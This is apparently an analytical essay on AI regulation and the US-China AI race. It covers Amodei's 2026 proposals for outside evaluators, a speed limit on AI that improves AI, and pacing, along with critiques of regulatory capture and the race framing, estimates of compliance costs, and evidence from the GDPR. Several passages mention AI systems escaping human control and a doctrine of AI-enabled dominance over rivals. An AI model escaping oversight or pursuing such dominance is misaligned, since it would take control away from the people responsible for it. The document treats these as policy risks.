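Amodei's views on AI rules changed more than his views on chips. In 2025 Anthropic supported disclosure laws because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, and a detailed law could have missed the worst of them. By June 2026 he thought the dangers were clear enough to regulate AI like aircraft. Under the blocking power that Anthropic proposed that month, outside testers would examine frontier models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, escape human control, and automate AI research.

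### From outside evaluators to a speed limit

By September Amodei had concluded that companies must also slow the rate at which their models improve. He cited the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident and a sharp acceleration in progress since the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI. He thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones they had. Now, he wrote, even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

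He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access that employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
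3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Stan reported that Amodei also asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chip-making equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres.

Under the essay's plan, American companies could slow down only as far as their lead over Chinese companies allowed, because otherwise Chinese projects would "pull ahead" (quoted in Shultz (2026), *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State*). Critics still objected that the plan would help China, most bluntly in the title of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The limit answers that objection in principle, but applying it requires knowing how long the lead is. If the lead is a few months, an error of two or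 three months could use up most of it.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) turned the proposals into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. Under the speed limit, a developer that had built a significantly more capable model would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve later models. This would give people time to study the model first.

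Under the pacing element, a qualified agency could block a model that reached a certain level of capability if its safety and security had not improved to match. The government could stop an internal training run as well as a release. Parekh calls these powers together close to "a license to train". Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and developers to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

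These proposals had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). In an essay published the same day, OpenAI's leaders also called for limits on capability but gave the government no role in enforcing them. They disclosed that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models in September. Sacks was therefore right that a company can slow down without the government's permission, though one pause doesn't show that competitors would all do so for long.

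### If the lead is only months

In Amodei's 2025 example, a quarter of a two-year lead, or six months, goes to safety. If the lead is six to nine months, as Sacks estimates, a quarter of it is only six to ten weeks, and even all of it is shorter than the extra year that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

The speed limit might fit within the American lead, however. A developer can keep using its older models for research during the waiting period, so it loses only the extra help that the new model would have given. Lifland has modelled the effect, generously assuming that a wait of 60 to 90 days starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in the models. AI would then take about two months longer to match the best human AI researchers, and 3.5 to 5 months longer to become able to do nearly all white-collar work. If Chinese developers didn't slow down at all, a six-month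 lead would shrink to between 1 and 2.5 months by the time AI could do that white-collar work, and a nine-month lead would shrink to between 4 and 5.5 months.

These estimates are very uncertain, as Lifland stresses, and the subtraction ignores any help Chinese developers get from American models. The estimates still show that the advertised length of a delay is a poor guide to how much it slows progress. Lifland expects Anthropic's 14-day wait to delay the two milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if the company maintains the wait throughout the acceleration. Postponing a large training run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

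Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time safety needs. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He therefore argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate. If Beijing seemed determined to race regardless, he thinks American developers should resume as slowly as they could without losing. That fallback is close to Amodei's plan, so their proposals differ mostly in what to try first.

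With a short lead, the United States can most easily adopt the parts of Amodei's plan that delay companies least. Evaluators can work while a company trains its models, and better security protects the lead. The speed limit is also feasible if it stays near its starting length, although Amodei would let an agency extend it substantially. The extra year or two he wants is not feasible unless chip controls lengthen the lead or China slows down as well.

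Chip controls would take time to work. A ban on new sales would leave China's existing chips in use, and a company that has enough chips "can make model after model", as Amodei told ChinaTalk. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That is convincing if the precautions delay American developers by weeks, but not by a year.

### Who benefits from the plan

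Critics on the left and the right accuse Amodei of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own rules to suit itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. The company already does the testing that Amodei wants the government to impose on its competitors.

Karpf also doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent. If Anthropic's funders paid them as much as the company's staff earn, they would depend on people who want the company to succeed. If they earned a fifth as much, they would soon apply for jobs there. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, have the backing of the government and the threat of large fines. Karpf thinks voluntary evaluators would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it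 collapsed.

This objection is strong against Anthropic's current arrangement but weaker against the November proposal, which would legally require every frontier developer to have the evaluators and would add government tests and a power to block training. A speed limit should also restrict the company whose new models are best at AI research the most, and that may well be Anthropic. A company that only wanted protection from lawsuits and awkward state laws would be unlikely to ask Congress to preserve both, as Anthropic has.

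The agreements between companies in September's second step are harder to defend. Companies that agree to develop more slowly could end up agreeing not to compete. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) carried the complaint that the companies wanted antitrust law set aside so they could "form a cartel". Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wanted regulation but warned against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

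Amodei's advice on how to pace AI development also suits Anthropic's interests. The government could cap the compute that developers use for AI research, or it could block models that become too capable for their safeguards. Amodei prefers blocking because it rewards developers for making models safer. Blocking would also favour whichever company could best persuade the agency that its models were safe, and Anthropic has built its reputation on safety. Lifland, who has no AI models to sell, prefers a cap on compute. Anthropic's interest in the outcome gives Congress a reason to seek advice from outside the industry, but it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong.

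Chip controls also benefit Anthropic by holding back its Chinese competitors. Stan reported that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made this point in a Chinese state newspaper. But the controls also restrict the chip companies that supply American developers, and many people with no stake in Anthropic support the controls.

### Chip controls and an agreement with Beijing

Amodei's plan is meant to keep China behind, but it also depends on China's eventual cooperation. Shultz argues that a company founder who inflames tensions with China makes it harder to work with the country whose help on AI safety America needs most. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, faults Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look like a threat to another and both end up less safe. China's commerce ministry called his September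 essay evidence that America sought "technological hegemony".

The longer American lead that Amodei wants as a buffer for safety work could itself be dangerous. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a warning by FP Analytics, a research group, that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the American advantage became permanent.

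Supporters of export controls can answer that the controls give China something to bargain for. In June Amodei described a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members, deny them to adversaries and gradually admit countries that met its standards. But he wants to hold "the line on export controls" while negotiating with China, so Beijing would have to accept a slowdown while it was still behind, with no promise of more chips in return. Its leaders might agree if they feared losing control of AI more than staying in second place.

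The two governments have cooperated to some extent on these terms. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in his November essay. Export controls were in force at the time, so they don't rule out every agreement. A hotline requires much less of China than a slowdown would, since neither country has to give up any AI progress to use one.

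## The case that the race framing is wrong

The gift objection assumes that the United States and China are in a race to develop AI, which one of them will win. Critics of this race framing make several separate claims. Some say that American companies promoted the idea because it was useful to them. Others say that nobody can win at AI in the way the word "race" implies, and still others say that American talk of a race pushes China into one. The first claim can be checked against lobbying records, but those records can't show whether a lead in AI lasts.

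### Contracts and lobbying

American alarm about Chinese AI dates mostly from 2017. That July, China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and in September Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would lead the world. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) noted a rise in "arms race" rhetoric the following spring.

Companies soon used the race framing to seek government money. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 investigation by the AI publication Transformer, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.) One official later concluded that it was just a sales pitch. Palantir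 and Scale AI, which both sell AI to the armed forces, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

The same argument has been used against antitrust law. When Mark Zuckerberg appeared before the Senate in April 2018, a press photographer captured his notes, which included an answer to give if he was asked about breaking up Facebook: "US tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies." *US-China AI Race* (2023), published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, traces this argument through later fights. In 2021 a trade group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper calling four antitrust bills a threat to national security. The group complained, for example, that limits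 on mergers would bind American firms but not their foreign rivals. Former senior defence officials then signed a similar letter, and Politico found that all twelve signatories had ties to organisations linked to or funded by the big technology companies.

In 2022, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce cited the race with China to argue against a federal privacy bill. The AI Now Institute points out that China was by then writing its own data-protection laws and enforcing antitrust law more strictly against Alibaba and Tencent, two of its largest technology companies.

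In 2024, opponents of California's SB 1047 extended the argument to AI safety rules. The bill would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". A year later the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race with China while Congress debated the ban on state AI laws. OpenAI's submission on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, according to Transformer, and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright limits on training data.

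*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach 2026) analysed six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses presented light regulation as the American way and as necessary to keep the American lead. Rijul Gupta, who runs the AI company DeepMedia, warned senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". He implied that China regulates too much, whereas the usual argument for light regulation is that China won't regulate at all.

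These records show that companies used the race argument against many kinds of rules, some of which had little to do with AI. They are weaker evidence that companies invented it. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) found that the related "cold war" framing came largely from state actors and policy pundits who saw AI as a matter of national security. The Biden administration's chip controls of October 2022 also fit this account better, since they cost Nvidia sales. Anthropic has used competition with China to argue for such controls, and Nvidia has used it to argue against them. Both companies probably chose the argument because officials already found it persuasive.

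The Transformer investigation draws largely on *When the chips are down* (2026), an academic paper that the investigation's author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others, so the two count as one body of evidence. The same author concedes that some advocates of the race framing are sincere.

A self-interested argument can still be true. Facebook stood to gain from the claim that breaking it up would strengthen Chinese companies, but a break-up might really have strengthened them. The lobbying record is a good reason to check such claims against evidence from people with no financial stake, but it doesn't show that they are false.

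### No finish line

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), law professors Arbel and Tokson object to comparing AI development to a race. Trump's AI Action Plan likens AI to the space race, which had a clear end when astronauts landed on the Moon. They argue that AI has no such endpoint, because the country that is behind can keep developing its models and catch up. In their view, a country could win for good only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it into permanent submission. Arbel and Tokson write that if officials mean this by winning, they should say so in public.

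A lead in AI models is also hard to keep because knowledge spreads. Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering. It kept its methods mostly secret, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

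If followers learn this much from the leader, slowing the leader slows them too. Suppose each month of American delay also delays Chinese developers by half a month. A rule that delays American developers by two months would then shorten their lead by only one month.

Arbel and Tokson concede that some American and allied leads have lasted for decades. Their examples are stealth aircraft and the machines that print the finest circuits on chips, both of which depend on factories, huge investment and manufacturing skills that are hard to copy. Their argument about leaks is therefore much stronger for models than for the chips and data centres that models run on.

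Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that the two countries are running different races. He says America is trying to reach AGI first, while China is trying to get good-enough AI into as much of its industry as possible. In his view, a benchmark lead that changes hands every week or two is almost worthless, and gaining it can cost ten times what the follower spends.

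Graylin's best evidence is that China declined to buy Nvidia's H200 chips when Trump offered them, although he thinks they perform about twice as well as Huawei's. He argues that a government trying to reach AGI as fast as possible would have bought them. But a government that expected a long contest and feared that Washington might cut off the supply again would also have had good reason to refuse.

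The race could have something like a finish line if AI takes over AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought called the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect even a small gap in capability to keep growing once AI does most AI research. They expect the leader to then use its AI to develop weapons and defences that could disable a rival's forces, including its nuclear deterrent, and finally to force every other AI programme to stop. The doctrine assumes that the leader can control such a powerful AI, which many experts doubt.

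In May 2026, Arbel and Tokson replied that returns to research usually diminish, and that hardware and electricity would limit growth even if ideas did not. The AI-driven acceleration that Amodei described in September makes the first step of the doctrine look much less speculative, but it doesn't establish the later steps. A rival six months behind on the same path will reach each point six months later, however fast both are moving, unless the leader uses those six months to stop the rival.

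The two sides therefore agree that lasting victory requires shutting down the other country's programme, but they disagree about whether AI would make that easy and safe. Arbel and Tokson point out that many of China's nuclear systems aren't connected to networks, so cyberattacks could not easily disable them, and that a country that feared such an attack might strike first. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", but in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he finds it plausible that AI could at some point let a leader make its advantage permanent.

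The "no finish line" argument convincingly rebuts the idea that losing a month must mean losing everything. It doesn't show that a lead is worthless, and Arbel and Tokson say outright that an American lead is worth having. They want lawmakers to weigh it against other benefits and drawbacks, as they do when they regulate medicines or cars. On that view, helping China is one possible drawback of a rule, and how much a rule helps China depends on the rule.

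### Mutually assured deregulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, accepts national security as the goal but disputes that removing rules would achieve it. He uses "Regulation Sacrifice" to mean the belief that extra speed now does more for a country's security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Its followers want to "win first, tidy up later". Abiri argues that this belief depends on three claims, all of which he rejects: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that being first brings more security than hasty development takes away.

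He doubts that a lead would last, and cites a leaderboard on which users compare chatbots. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although America had about ten times as much computing power for AI. Falling costs, published research and the movement of researchers between companies helped others catch up. Models that are close on one leaderboard can be further apart elsewhere, but the figures are a good reason not to expect any lead to last.

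Abiri argues that rules need not slow anyone, relying largely on evidence from other industries. The American medicines regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after reforms that began with a 1992 law. This shows that a regulator can become faster, but not that regulated companies move faster than unregulated ones. He also reports that Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it. That is good evidence that China restrains its developers, but it also suggests that such checks can take a long time.

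His most original argument is that removing safeguards makes a country less secure. He divides the dangers into three periods, borrowed from testimony that Amodei gave in 2023:

- In the first year or so, cheap AI helps foreign propagandists and hackers. Abiri mentions a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly pushed down share prices in May 2023. Labels that record where an image came from, disclosure rules and legal liability would all make such attacks harder, and without regulation companies have little reason to adopt them.
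- Over one to three years, AI could help more people make biological weapons. Protection depends on testing models before release and on screening orders for synthetic DNA, and a government that has given up oversight can't enforce either.
- Later, competing countries would have reason to cut short the testing of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. If such a system escaped control, nobody could recall it.

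Abiri also disputes the view that democracies must build such AI first to make it safe. He argues that being first would achieve little if others could copy the system and remove its safeguards. Researchers have already removed the safety training from an openly released Meta model at little cost.

The argument is strongest for rules that protect against an attack whichever country's AI the attacker used. A company that screens DNA orders can stop a dangerous one even if the customer designed it with a Chinese model, and the screening doesn't slow any AI developer. The argument is weaker for rules that cover only American models. If Chinese developers can match an American model within months and publish the weights, a propagandist can soon use the Chinese model without the American safeguards. Abiri cites the rapid spread of AI as evidence against a lasting lead, but that spread also limits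 what one country's rules can do. He recognises this problem and calls for countries to coordinate their oversight.

In the last step of the argument, each country treats the other's lack of rules as a reason to drop its own rules, and both end up more exposed. This is the "mutually assured deregulation" of the title, a play on the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. The American deregulation is well documented. As evidence that China has deregulated too, Abiri cites the final version of its 2023 rules on generative AI, which dropped a general licensing requirement from the draft. But China kept its security assessments and its controls on what chatbots may say, and Abiri himself describes its retreat as narrower, so the deregulation has so far been less mutual than the title suggests.

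His argument refutes the general claim that fewer rules mean more security. But it can't show whether a particular rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and he says he isn't arguing for any particular approach to regulation.

### Can talk of a race start one?

Arbel and Tokson think the race framing may help cause a race by feeding a security dilemma, in which each country's investment seems to confirm the other's fears. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply this argument to AI far more capable than people. They judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing" to build such AI, but that American policy could provoke China to try. They want the United States to improve AI safety both alone and with others, and to avoid starting a race that it might lose, that might lead to war, or that might end with nobody in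 control of the AI.

The most direct evidence that words alone have this effect is an anecdote. The China scholar Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when Trump's AI Action Plan came out in July 2025. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. The remark is believable, but it doesn't show that any Chinese policy changed.

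American actions have had clearer effects. Graylin, who was working in China when the chip restrictions arrived, says that officials telephoned his friends in the chip industry the next day to offer money and customers. The Chinese government later made data centres buy some of their chips from domestic suppliers. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the restrictions raised the cost of developing AI in China, and suggests they may also have made open models more attractive. This supports the view that American pressure changes what China does, but China had wanted its own chip industry for decades, so the restrictions probably sped up an existing effort.

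The events of 2017 also count against the strongest version of the claim. China announced its goal of leading the world in AI, and much of the American alarm was a response. Xi Jinping told senior officials in 2018 to occupy the "high ground" in critical AI technologies, and in 2025 he called AI a strategic technology, according to Abiri. Chinese leaders plainly want to lead in AI, but that doesn't mean they are racing to build AGI. Transformer notes that China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy doesn't mention AGI.

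Even if American talk of a race helped start one, dropping the word would not end it, because each government would still see the other's data centres and weapons programmes. The framing also has not ruled out all cooperation, since Trump and Xi discussed AI safety guardrails in Beijing in May 2026.

Racing can also be a bad idea even if the race is real. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), Katja Grace accepts that AI developers are racing but doubts that going fast is clearly in their own interest. If the winner builds a system it can't control, finishing first may be no better than finishing second. This argument applies whether or not companies exaggerate, and whether or not China's ambition is sincere.

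The historian Niall Ferguson sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers (Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). American companies would have reason to rush to stay ahead of each other even if China had no AI industry. A federal rule that bound every American developer could ease that pressure without China's agreement, although Chinese companies would still be competing with American ones.

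## How much do rules slow AI developers?

The argument that regulation hands China an advantage holds only if American rules slow American developers enough to matter, but hardly anyone has tried to estimate the slowdown. Scott Alexander made the most explicit attempt. In a short calculation in Astral Codex Ten, he estimated it at 1 or 2% and concluded that America's tenfold advantage in compute would fall to about 9.8 times.

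### From training costs to days

Alexander bases his estimate on METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test AI models for dangerous abilities. He guesses that they spend about $5 million and $15 million a year, and allows $25 million for OpenAI to do similar work because it pays higher salaries. He expected GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so testing would be at most 0.1% of that. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1% instead. He adds perhaps another 1% for what campaigners would ask for next, such as outside audits and location checks on chips.

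If training costs 2% more and the budget stays the same, a developer can buy about 2% less compute. An American model that would have had ten times the compute of the best Chinese model would instead have about 9.8 times as much.

Alexander thinks a tenfold compute advantage adds one to two years to the lead. If each doubling of the advantage adds the same amount of time, and a tenfold advantage adds *T* days, then a cost increase of *x* shortens the lead by *T* × log₁₀(1 + *x*) days. For his 2% cost increase, the logarithm is 0.0086, so the loss is about three days if *T* is one year and about six if it is two.

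The result depends on five assumptions:

1. The developer's budget is fixed, so every extra dollar for compliance comes out of compute.
2. The quality of a model depends mainly on its training compute.
3. Each doubling of the compute advantage is worth the same amount of time, and the rule holds for very small changes too.
4. Chinese developers' compute and costs stay as they are.
5. Compliance takes money but doesn't hold up any work.

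Assuming a fixed budget probably overstates the loss of compute, because a developer that can raise more money would give up some profit and keep its compute. The estimate that ten times the compute is worth one to two years of progress may also be too high, since David Sacks puts the whole American lead at six to nine months. If it is worth only six months, losing 2% of compute would delay a developer by about a day and a half.

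Alexander considers that he might be wrong by a factor of ten and that there might be ten such burdens. By the same formula, a single 10% increase in training costs would shorten the lead by 15 to 30 days. Ten such increases would multiply training costs by 2.6 and shorten the lead by five to ten months, which is roughly the whole lead on Sacks's estimate. Alexander's reassurance therefore holds for a few cheap rules but not for a long series of expensive ones.

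The hardest assumption to accept is that compliance only costs money. The people Alexander consulted named delay as one of the main burdens, and he counted it as part of a percentage of training costs. But delay doesn't become less important as the training budget grows. If a legal review holds up development for a week, the American lead shrinks by a week, which is more than the loss from a 2% rise in costs.

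### Krishnan's reply

Rohit Krishnan, who writes the blog Strange Loop Canon, bases his reply, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, on this weakness. He agrees with most of Alexander's points but rejects the conclusion. He argues that the 1 or 2% figure would be right only if a company could keep its safety evaluators separate from everyone else, and that no organisation works like that. In his view, new requirements add "coordination friction", so teams try fewer ideas in the same time.

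His example is Facebook's legal department, which he puts at about 2,000 of 80,000 employees, or 2.5%. He thinks the strain it puts on the business is far greater than 2.5%, though he grants that the lawyers also prevent harm and that Facebook presumably finds the slowdown worthwhile. The example makes a hidden burden plausible, but he doesn't measure it, and a legal department also handles contracts and lawsuits that have little to do with any one regulation.

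Krishnan also doubts that the brilliant 22-year-olds whom AI companies want to hire would welcome more compliance work. A reader disagreed in the comments, writing that most of their many friends in AI research wanted AI built with some care and that many had ended up at Anthropic. Both are only giving impressions, but Anthropic's ability to recruit is some evidence that a reputation for caution doesn't drive good researchers away.

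The disagreement matters because slowdowns accumulate. On Alexander's assumptions, a permanent 2% rise in costs shortens the US lead once, by three to six days. If the rules instead make a developer work 2% slower, it loses about a week every year.

Krishnan makes concessions that limit his argument. He notes that the large developers already spend enormous sums on testing and monitoring their models, and he regards much safety work as ordinary engineering that any company needs to sell a decent product. A law slows a company only to the extent that it requires work the company wouldn't have done anyway. He also writes that most of the rules now on offer don't yet seem likely to turn America into "the Brussels of AI". His argument gives more reason to worry about many overlapping rules than about SB 53.

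### A year of California's law

AI companies hold most of the data that could settle how much rules slow them down. They know when each model finished training, when it went on sale, and who had to approve it in between. They could also count the hours researchers spend on compliance and ask candidates who turned down jobs why they did.

An outsider could compare developers above and below California's $500 million revenue threshold, before and after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to eTrade for all. If Krishnan is right, the delay between finishing and releasing a model should have grown more at the companies above the threshold, and their models should have improved more slowly than before. But only a handful of companies are that large, so one unusual model could change the result. These companies also use AI most heavily to speed up their own research, which could hide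 a slowdown of several weeks.

Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, or even a good estimate of what compliance has cost. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, reviewed the law a year after it passed and noted "striking advances" during that year in areas from mathematics to coding. The law didn't stop progress, but it is still unknown whether progress would have been slightly faster without it.

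Even a careful measurement of the first year might soon be out of date, because California still has to decide how detailed companies' safety frameworks must be and how officials should sort through incident reports. Singer and colleagues also want the state to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Stricter choices would mean more work for developers.

California's experience should be a fair guide to the laws in New York and Illinois, since the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It would be a poor guide to licensing. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened California's law, SB 53, and that the final version dropped provisions on safety and liability. If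 compliance costs are low, that would be partly because of what the companies got removed.

### Delayed release and delayed development

When a rule makes developers wait, the length of the wait is a first estimate of how much it slows them. The table compares three kinds of delay with American leads of three and nine months, Sacks's lowest and highest estimates. It counts every day of waiting as a day lost and assumes that Chinese developers don't slow down.

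| Rule | What has to wait | A three-month lead becomes | A nine-month lead becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day test before release | Public release | 2 months | 8 months |
| 90-day test before release | Public release | 0 | 6 months |
| One wait of 60 to 90 days before a model helps build its successor | Use of the model in AI research | 0 to 1 month | 6 to 7 months |

The rows for testing show the lead in models that the public can use. During a 90-day test, a developer can still use the new model in its own research. If an American company starts with a three-month lead, a Chinese competitor may be selling an equally good model by the time the test ends. But the American company will have spent those three months working on its next model, so its lead in development can stay at three months.

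A wait like the one in Amodei's speed limit directly affects development. The table overstates the loss from one such wait, because older models can keep helping with research. But the losses add up when every new model has to wait. Eli Lifland estimated that, in that case, development would be 3.5 to 5 months behind by the time AI can do nearly all white-collar work. That would turn a three-month American lead into a Chinese lead of up to two months. So a 90-day test and a 90-day wait can have very different effects on the race, even if they look identical in a bill.

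Holding back a release can still slow development a little, because the company can't earn money from the new model or learn from how customers use it in the meantime. The delay also slows competitors that rely on distillation, since they can't train on the answers of a model they can't access.

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) offers the most direct evidence on how regulation affects releases by frontier developers. Researchers at GovAI, which studies AI governance, collected 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies made 11% of these releases later in the European Union than in the United States, or not at all. For Britain the share was 7%. The researchers searched public sources for the most likely reason in each case, and tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases to regulation,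 mainly data-protection law.

These delays kept models from European users, but they aren't evidence that anyone built the next model later. They also had little effect on users' access to the very best models. Only one model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, reached the EU late while it ranked highest in the world. Its web version arrived after 71 days, but European programmers could build on the model from the day it came out in America.

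The delays also became rarer. In the first five months of 2026, no model that the companies released publicly in America came late to either market. GovAI suggests that the companies' compliance teams had matured, and that regulators had clarified how data-protection law applies to language models. If so, much of the earlier delay came from uncertainty about the law, some of which disappeared as companies and regulators gained experience. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays, but its rules for general-purpose models became enforceable only in August 2026, so it may still do so.

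An American test would apply in the companies' home market, where they couldn't easily postpone a release, so they would have more reason to prepare early and finish the test quickly. They would also lose more if the testers were slow.

### What data protection cost in Europe

Most of these delays stem from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a data-protection law that the EU began to enforce in May 2018. It lets people see and delete the data companies hold about them, and requires companies to keep data secure and report breaches. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Economists have studied the GDPR's costs in far more detail than those of any AI law.

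*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European firms with similar American firms in the same industries, before and after the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, took effect. It uses a difference-in-differences design, which attributes to the GDPR any change among the European firms beyond the change among the American ones. Two years after the law took effect, the European firms stored an estimated 26% less data and used an estimated 15% less computing than they would have without it.

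Demirer and colleagues inferred from this change in behaviour that the GDPR had made data 22% more expensive to use. Because data is a small part of most firms' spending, their total production costs rose by much less, about 0.1% in manufacturing, 0.2% in services and 0.6% in software. The method captures some of the hidden burden that Krishnan worries about, such as record-keeping and the fear of fines, because it is based on what firms did rather than on their compliance bills. But it leaves out any loss of innovation and excludes multinational companies, which include the frontier developers.

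Frey and Presidente (2024) estimated the effect of the GDPR, the EU's data privacy law, by comparing firms that depended more and less on European markets. Technology firms' sales didn't fall, but their profits fell by 2.1% because the law raised their expenses and wage bills. An earlier version of the study, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), found that large technology companies were relatively unaffected while small ones lost almost twice as much profit as the average firm. Facebook reportedly hired about 1,000 engineers, managers and lawyers to deal with the GDPR (VoxEU, *How data privacy regulation shaped firm performance globally*), which a start-up couldn't have done. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the heavier burden on small firms as the robust finding in this research, and the average costs as smaller than the rhetoric on either side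 suggests.

Investment in new companies fell more sharply. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared European technology ventures with those in the United States and elsewhere, and found fewer and smaller deals in Europe after 2018. The number of European deals fell by 26%, according to Johnson's (2023) review, *Economic research on privacy regulation*. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that American investors had pulled back from Europe, especially from newer and data-related ventures.

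If some of that money went to American start-ups instead, the comparison with America exaggerates Europe's loss. But an opponent of AI rules could fairly say that investment moving to a rival is the danger. This is the European finding that most supports the gift objection, though it concerns young companies, not frontier model developers.

Some of the GDPR's effects took time to appear. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on Online Usage Behavior* (2024) found that weekly visits to 6,387 websites were down 4.9% after three months and 10% after eighteen. The decline deepened as regulators enforced the law, and the smallest websites were among those that lost the most. A study of SB 53's first year could miss similarly delayed effects.

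Johnson warns that the GDPR is hard to study because it covered most of Europe at once and many companies changed their practices worldwide, which affected the American firms that researchers wanted to use for comparison. Compliance was also uneven. In one survey, most firms said they weren't ready when enforcement began, and websites that had cut back on outside tracking companies in May 2018 were using as many as before within a few months. Studies of the GDPR may therefore understate the effects strict enforcement would have had.

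These studies show who bears the burden of a rule better than they predict how long it would delay frontier AI. They suggest that a rule is much easier for OpenAI to bear than for a start-up, which supports exemptions like California's for smaller developers. But none of them measured how quickly a company could build a better product. The GDPR also restricts the use of personal data, which firms throughout the economy rely on, while SB 53 requires a few very rich companies to write reports. A law that limited the data developers could train on would be much more like the GDPR.

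### China's own rules

*China races ahead of U.S. on AI regulation* (Axios, 2023) reported that many people in the American technology industry thought regulation slowed development, and so saw China's head start in regulating AI as an advantage for the United States. This is the same argument as the objection that American regulation would help China, with the countries reversed. The next two years provided a rough test of it.

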